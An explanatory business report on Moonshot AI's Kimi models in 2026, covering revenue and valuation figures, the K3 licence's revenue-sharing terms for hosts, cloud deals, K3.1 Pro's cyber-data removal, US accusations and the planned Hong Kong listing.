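| Date in 2026 | ARR | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | Above $100 million | Unnamed sources, in the Chinese outlet Jiemian |
| April | $200 million | An estimate by Sacra |
| Mid-June | Above $300 million | The Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily |

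CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026) relays the $100 million figure for annual recurring revenue (ARR). The $200 million figure has some support from Moonshot's financial adviser, whom Fortune quoted as putting ARR above that amount. The $300 million figure has also appeared with an April date, which is almost certainly a mistake. LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO*, an article on Moonshot's plans for a stock listing, dates it to mid-June, and Sacra independently gives the same figure for June.

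None of these figures is audited, and LatePost points out that "ARR" has two meanings. Annual *recurring* revenue normally counts subscriptions, which are fairly stable. An annual *run rate* extrapolates all recent income, including income from API use and one-off projects, to a full year. Moonshot published its figures without specifying which meaning applies. If they are run rates, $300 million means about $25 million in a recent month.

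Cathay Capital's *Behind the Term Sheet* (2026), an investor's account of the same period, claims that K2.5's monthly revenue passed Moonshot's total for 2025 within twenty days and then doubled every month. The doubling is hard to accept, because growth at that rate from $100 million in early March would have brought ARR to about $800 million by early June, well over twice the reported figure. The first part of the claim implies that Moonshot earned less than about $8 million in all of 2025, since an ARR of $100 million is about $8 million a month. That seems very low for a company with tens of millions of users, and Cathay gives no amounts. But if it is even approximately right, K2 had been free to download for six months without bringing in much money.

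Most of the rise in Moonshot's valuation came before the end of March. Moonshot raised $500 million in late 2025, at a valuation that LatePost puts at about $4.3 billion, and by February it had nearly completed a round of more than $700 million. CnTechPost reports that in March it was seeking another $1 billion at a valuation of $18 billion, up to 180 times its ARR. In May it raised $2 billion at a valuation above $20 billion. The multiple fell to about 100 times ARR because ARR had roughly doubled while the valuation rose only slightly. Moonshot needed much of this money for computing power. After K2.5 came out, it had to ration API capacity, and CnTechPost reports that some business customers offered commitments and prepayments worth tens of millions of dollars to secure access. Chip supply was probably limiting revenue then as much as demand was.

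The figures for March to June do not separate chatbot subscriptions from API income. DIGITIMES's *Moonshot AI welcomes Musk challenge as enterprise API revenue hits 70%* (2026) gives the nearest split, with business API income at about 70% of revenue in July, just after K3's release. That would be a large change for a company that had focused on consumers from the start, but the share may have been lower under K2.5. These figures also do not separate China from other countries. The named corporate users are American, while CnTechPost credits part of the demand to a craze in China for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people could run on Kimi.

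### What the adoption figures count

The number of downloads doesn't show how widely K2.5 is used, because a company can download it once and serve a million people with it, and some downloaded copies are never used. Renamed models are also harder to trace. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded after a seven-month investigation that American use of Chinese open-weight models was already widespread but hard to track, because a company can adapt a model and build it into other products without naming its origin.

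Token share measures actual use, but only on the platform that reports it. OpenRouter's figures exclude companies that run K2.6 on their own computers or pay Moonshot directly. Token share is also higher for models that write at length. In Artificial Analysis's tests, K2 Thinking used more than twice as many tokens as DeepSeek's model to answer the same questions.

ARR measures Moonshot's own revenue, including revenue from Kimi app users who don't know about open weights, but excludes what inference providers earn from the model. If DoorDash hosted K2.6 itself, it would save money, but Moonshot would record no revenue from that use.

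None of the three can show what publishing the weights achieved, because Moonshot changed other things at the same time. K2.5 was a better model than K2, was much cheaper than Claude, and arrived as demand for agents was growing. The licence was essentially the same for both models, so it cannot explain why revenue grew rapidly in early 2026 and not in the summer of 2025. Publishing the weights may still have helped by giving developers six months to test Kimi and build software for it. Measuring that effect would require comparing Kimi with an equally good and cheap version that Moonshot had kept closed.

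Composer 2 is the clearest case where access to the weights mattered, because Cursor retrained Moonshot's model. Even for Composer 2, no published figures show whether Moonshot earned anything.

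## Kimi K3 in 2026: open weights with a claim on hosting revenue

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as K2. At first only Moonshot sold access to it. On 19 July the company stopped taking new consumer subscriptions because it had run short of computing power. It published the weights on 27 July, as it had promised, under a new licence. Most companies that want to host K3 and sell access to it must first sign an agreement with Moonshot, which has sought up to 30% of the revenue from large ones.

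LatePost reports that during the pause Moonshot reserved its capacity for people who already paid. The API stayed open to software developers, according to Interconnects' *Kimi K3*. Moonshot was turning away people who wanted to pay, two years after it had spent heavily on advertising to attract free users. Its president, Zhang Yutong, wrote on 18 July that ARR from business customers had multiplied since the launch, but gave no amount.

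The demand came from K3's quality. In July it ranked third on Artificial Analysis's main index, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Lambert, who writes Interconnects, estimated that K3 had cut the best closed models' lead from 6–9 months to 3–5 months. K3 selects 16 of 896 experts for each token, a slightly smaller share than K2 does. Moonshot says this and other design changes made K3's training about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's.

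Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens for K3, five times K2's launch price, and $15 per million output tokens, six times K2's launch price. Claude Sonnet 4 had cost the same a year earlier. A coding job that had cost $1.70 on K2 cost $9 on K3.

### What the licence requires

Moonshot AI's K3 licence still lets anyone download, modify and redistribute the model free of charge. The new condition concerns "Model as a Service", which the licence defines as giving third parties access to a language model, for example through an API, with "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". The definition excludes services that only pass requests to another host and products that only use a model inside particular features.

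A company that runs such a business needs a separate agreement with Moonshot for any commercial use of K3 if its revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeds $20 million over any twelve consecutive months. All revenue counts towards the threshold, whether or not it comes from K3, and the business itself does not have to involve K3. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, would therefore need an agreement even to put K3 inside a word processor.

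The naming duty from the K2 licence remains, with the same thresholds of 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue for the product. Neither condition applies to internal use, defined as use that gives no third party access to the model, its capabilities or its outputs. Under this narrow definition, a company whose staff read K3's summaries is using it internally, but a company that sends customers letters written by K3 arguably is not. The distinction matters only to companies large enough for one of the conditions to apply.

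Three invented firms, each running the model on its own computers, show how the terms changed:

| Firm | K2 licence | K3 licence |
|---|---|---|
| An insurer with $5 billion in yearly revenue, for its own staff only | No duty | No duty |
| A coding product earning $30 million a month, with the model built in | Display "Kimi K2" | Display "Kimi K3" |
| A host earning $25 million a year from API access | No duty | Sign an agreement with Moonshot |

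The host is by far the smallest of the three, and the only one whose position got worse. It earns about $2.1 million a month, roughly a tenth of the naming threshold, so it had no obligations under the K2 licence. The coding firm earns fourteen times as much but still needs no agreement. It would need one if it also sold an API that let customers send their own prompts to K3.

The coding firm could also avoid displaying the name by using K3 through Moonshot's own products or through "certified inference partners", which the licence exempts. Under the K2 licence, it was unclear whether Cursor had to name Kimi when it built Composer 2 on a model hosted by Fireworks. For a similar product built on K3, that would depend on whether the host was a certified partner. The exemption gives large product makers a reason to use hosts that have an agreement with Moonshot.

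### What a 30% share takes

The licence does not set a fee. The 30% figure comes from *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon over Kimi K3 revenue*, a Reuters report of 26 August published by The Jerusalem Post. Unnamed sources told Reuters that Moonshot was seeking up to 30% from the large cloud providers, in line with the terms it had outlined for other major customers.

K3 launched at $15 per million output tokens. A 30% share of that is $4.50, which leaves the host $10.50. On the $9 coding job, Moonshot would receive $2.70. If the hypothetical host above earned all its $25 million from K3, it would owe Moonshot up to $7.5 million a year.

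The share is large because it comes out of revenue, not profit. Suppose a host spends $9 on computing and other costs to produce a million output tokens. Without the share it would make $6 on them, and with the share it would make $1.50. To keep the full $15, it would have to charge about $21.43, while Moonshot could keep selling at $15. The arrangement also suits Moonshot when its own chips are busy, because the host pays for the computing, although Moonshot earns less per token than it would from its own API.

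### Why most users need a host

K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, more than two and a half times as much as K2 Thinking's. An Nvidia H200, a high-end AI chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a host needs at least twelve to hold one copy of the model, not counting memory for the text that users send. In practice, that means two eight-chip servers. *Deploying Kimi K3 on AWS*, a post from Amazon's cloud business reproduced by HKU SPACE, says that models of this size need purpose-built infrastructure.

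Running the model is expensive too. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that K3's successor has about 104 billion active parameters. Moonshot made the successor by training K3 further, so K3 presumably has about the same number, roughly three times as many as K2. This increase explains part of the higher price, but probably not all of it, since the output price rose sixfold.

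Analysts told Reuters that few customers were likely to run K3 themselves, so the exemption for internal use mainly helps large organisations. Everyone else needs a host, and large hosts will almost always exceed the $20 million threshold. Moonshot can therefore charge for most use of K3 while keeping the download free.

### The cloud agreements

Moonshot was already moving towards the large cloud providers before K3 came out. On 10 July, IT168's *月之暗面Kimi借助亚马逊云科技推进全球业务发展* (2026) reported on Moonshot's work with Amazon and quoted Huang Zhenxin, the head of Moonshot's enterprise business. Huang said that Moonshot concentrated on the models and chose to leave the "last mile", fitting them to particular industries and customers, to partners such as Amazon. Amazon's model service, Bedrock, already offered K2.5, whose licence did not require Amazon to pay Moonshot.

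Chinasoft, a Chinese IT services company, announced a revenue-sharing agreement with Moonshot in July without disclosing the split. By late August Moonshot had signed similar agreements with some smaller cloud platforms and was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Reuters' sources described those talks as early. The companies had yet to agree on the split, access to data and how to audit the number of tokens used. Without an audit, payments to Moonshot would be based on each host's own token count.

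Amazon was the first of the three to go ahead. On 21 September, 吕 (2026) reported for the business news service Yicai, in *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地*, that Bedrock had added K3 and that usage-based revenue sharing had taken effect. Alibaba's cloud has a similar agreement. TMTPost's *亚马逊官宣接入Kimi K3，Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* calls the Amazon deal the first in which a Chinese developer supplies one of the three big global clouds in return for a share of revenue. Neither report gives the percentage, so it is unclear whether Moonshot got its 30%.

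Microsoft's customers can use K3 through Fireworks, which was offering the model on Microsoft Foundry by 30 July, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). No direct agreement between Moonshot and Microsoft or Google appears to have become public by early December.

### Reach, price and partial openness

The newsletter Interconnected, which is separate from Interconnects, gives the most favourable explanation of the licence. It says Moonshot still needs other companies' computers to reach customers it cannot serve itself, and the new terms let it collect some of the revenue. But Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low", because nearly every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

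Lambert thinks Chinese labs in general first published their models for practical reasons, to gain adoption, attention and feedback. He thinks their real strategy, much like that of Anthropic or OpenAI, is to build the best model they can. If he is right, Moonshot had less need to give hosts free use of K3 once developers knew Kimi.

Critics were more concerned about price. On K3's Hugging Face page, one user called it "a licensable model" and argued that hosts would not compete on price because each needed Moonshot's permission. The same user estimated that the hardware would cost around $1 million, more than most companies below the threshold could afford. Another replied that the model was free for personal use, and that it was fair for a developer with such high costs to protect it from very large companies.

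There is some evidence for the point about price, but it is weak. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven providers offering K3 on OpenRouter on the day the weights came out, most of them at Moonshot's prices. However, hosts often begin by matching the developer's prices, and the published licence does not fix a price. A 30% share would still leave hosts less room to undercut Moonshot, so it could weaken competition among them. It cannot protect Moonshot from competition with other models. In October the company charged $2 and $10 for K3's successor, a third less than for K3.

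The critic was wrong to add that no company could use K3 without permission, because the insurer and the coding firm in the example need none. Even so, how freely customers can use the model now depends on how they get it. Databricks, an American data company, calls the Kimi models on its platform "proprietary models developed by Moonshot", and its terms forbid customers from using the models' output to train a competing system. The K3 licence does not impose this rule on people who download the weights. Thinking Machines, which trained its own model partly on output from K2.5, would have to check such terms if it did this again through a hosting company.

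Willison credits Moonshot with consistently calling K3 "open weight" rather than "open source". The licence is also no longer called "modified MIT". In July, however, Huang spoke of keeping to an original aim of openness and sharing, a claim that fits the free download better than the hosting terms.

Other developers are moving towards the same arrangement. Alibaba used to sell its largest Qwen models only through its own cloud. Days after K3's launch, it announced it would publish the weights of the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen 3.8, and Reuters' sources say it too wants a share of revenue from major users. China's leader, Xi Jinping, had committed the country's AI industry to open source in a speech the same week. His commitment probably makes it harder for Chinese companies to close their best models again, and makes charging the hosts more attractive.

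### K3.1 Pro and the removal of hacking data

Moonshot released K3.1 Pro on 23 October. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training and lists its context length as a million tokens, which the team had said a year earlier was too expensive to serve. As with K3, Moonshot sold access first and published the weights later, on 4 November. TechNode's report on the weights mentions no change in the licence.

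The model was close to the best closed ones. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, and that it costs half as much as Opus. Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models in November.

Releasing the weights of such a capable model raised a concern about misuse that K2 had not. A company that hosts a closed model can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, but no company can recall weights that people have downloaded. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the release would not extend what freely available models could do in that area.

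Moonshot tested the effect by measuring how often models could exploit real flaws in software:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro as published | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal kept K3.1 Pro below DeepSeek's model, which fits the stated aim. But it eliminated only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, and the published model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. Anyone with enough computing power could also train the weights further on the missing material. The measure reduced the risk somewhat, but it also took away some ability that Moonshot could have sold in a closed model.

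### Accusations and the risk of sanctions

After K3 came out, US officials added to Anthropic's February accusation of distillation by accusing Moonshot of copying from Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, and of illegally acquiring Nvidia chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that he might put Moonshot on a trade blacklist. Moonshot denied that distillation explained K3's performance and told China's *National Business Daily* that the gains came from its own changes to the architecture. Lambert thinks distillation contributed a little at most. The published design changes support Moonshot's account, but they cannot show what data Moonshot used.

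The new licence makes a blacklist more dangerous for Moonshot. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who has argued that courts might treat downloading an open model as an exempt transfer of information. But a host that pays Moonshot under a contract is plainly doing business with it. The US government could forbid that through sanctions or a Commerce Department rule against risky technology transactions with companies from "foreign adversary" countries. An American host of K2 could argue that it had no dealings with Moonshot, but a large host of K3 could not, and it would lose the right to offer the model without its agreement.

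*US cloud giants in talks to host China's Kimi K3* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online, presented the talks as proof of a gap between Washington's rhetoric and what American companies want. The Amazon agreement partly supports this view, since the accusations did not prevent it. But Cursor's plan to explore phasing out Chinese models suggests that political risk still matters to customers.

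### The Hong Kong listing and rivals' revenue

At the end of 2025, Yang said Moonshot was in no hurry to list its shares. By July 2026 the company had asked investors to approve a listing in Hong Kong, according to *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). A funding round that month valued it at $35 billion. LatePost reported in early September that Moonshot had filed confidentially with the exchange and was raising more money at a valuation of about $50 billion. Moonshot declined to comment.

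Moonshot hoped to raise $3 billion by listing in Hong Kong, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). To qualify, it first had to replace its overseas holding company with a Chinese one, which The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* links to new rules from Chinese regulators. Ruberry (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing*, reported that Moonshot was also considering Shanghai because it needed cash and many companies were waiting to list in Hong Kong. By October, it was aiming to list in the first quarter of 2027, according to Kitson (2026), in *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO*.

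LatePost's figures for rivals, with yuan converted at about 6.7 to the dollar, give some idea of what investors were comparing:

| Company | Revenue in 2026 | ARR |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Not published | Above $300 million in June |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | $142 million, January to June | $1.6 billion in August |
| MiniMax | $117 million, January to June | Above $800 million in August |
| DeepSeek | $71 million, January to July | Not reported |

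Moonshot looks expensive on these numbers. Its $50 billion valuation is about 167 times its June ARR, while Zhipu's market value of $66 billion is about 41 times its August ARR. The comparison is unfair to Moonshot because its ARR figure predates K3 and the others' do not. ARR can also be much higher than actual income. Zhipu's August figure implies about $133 million a month, nearly as much as it earned in the first half of the year. DeepSeek, valued at around $74 billion, had less revenue than either Zhipu or MiniMax, so investors were paying for more than current sales.

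Moonshot has not published what it earns from hosts. Because it filed confidentially, its accounts will stay private until it issues a public prospectus.
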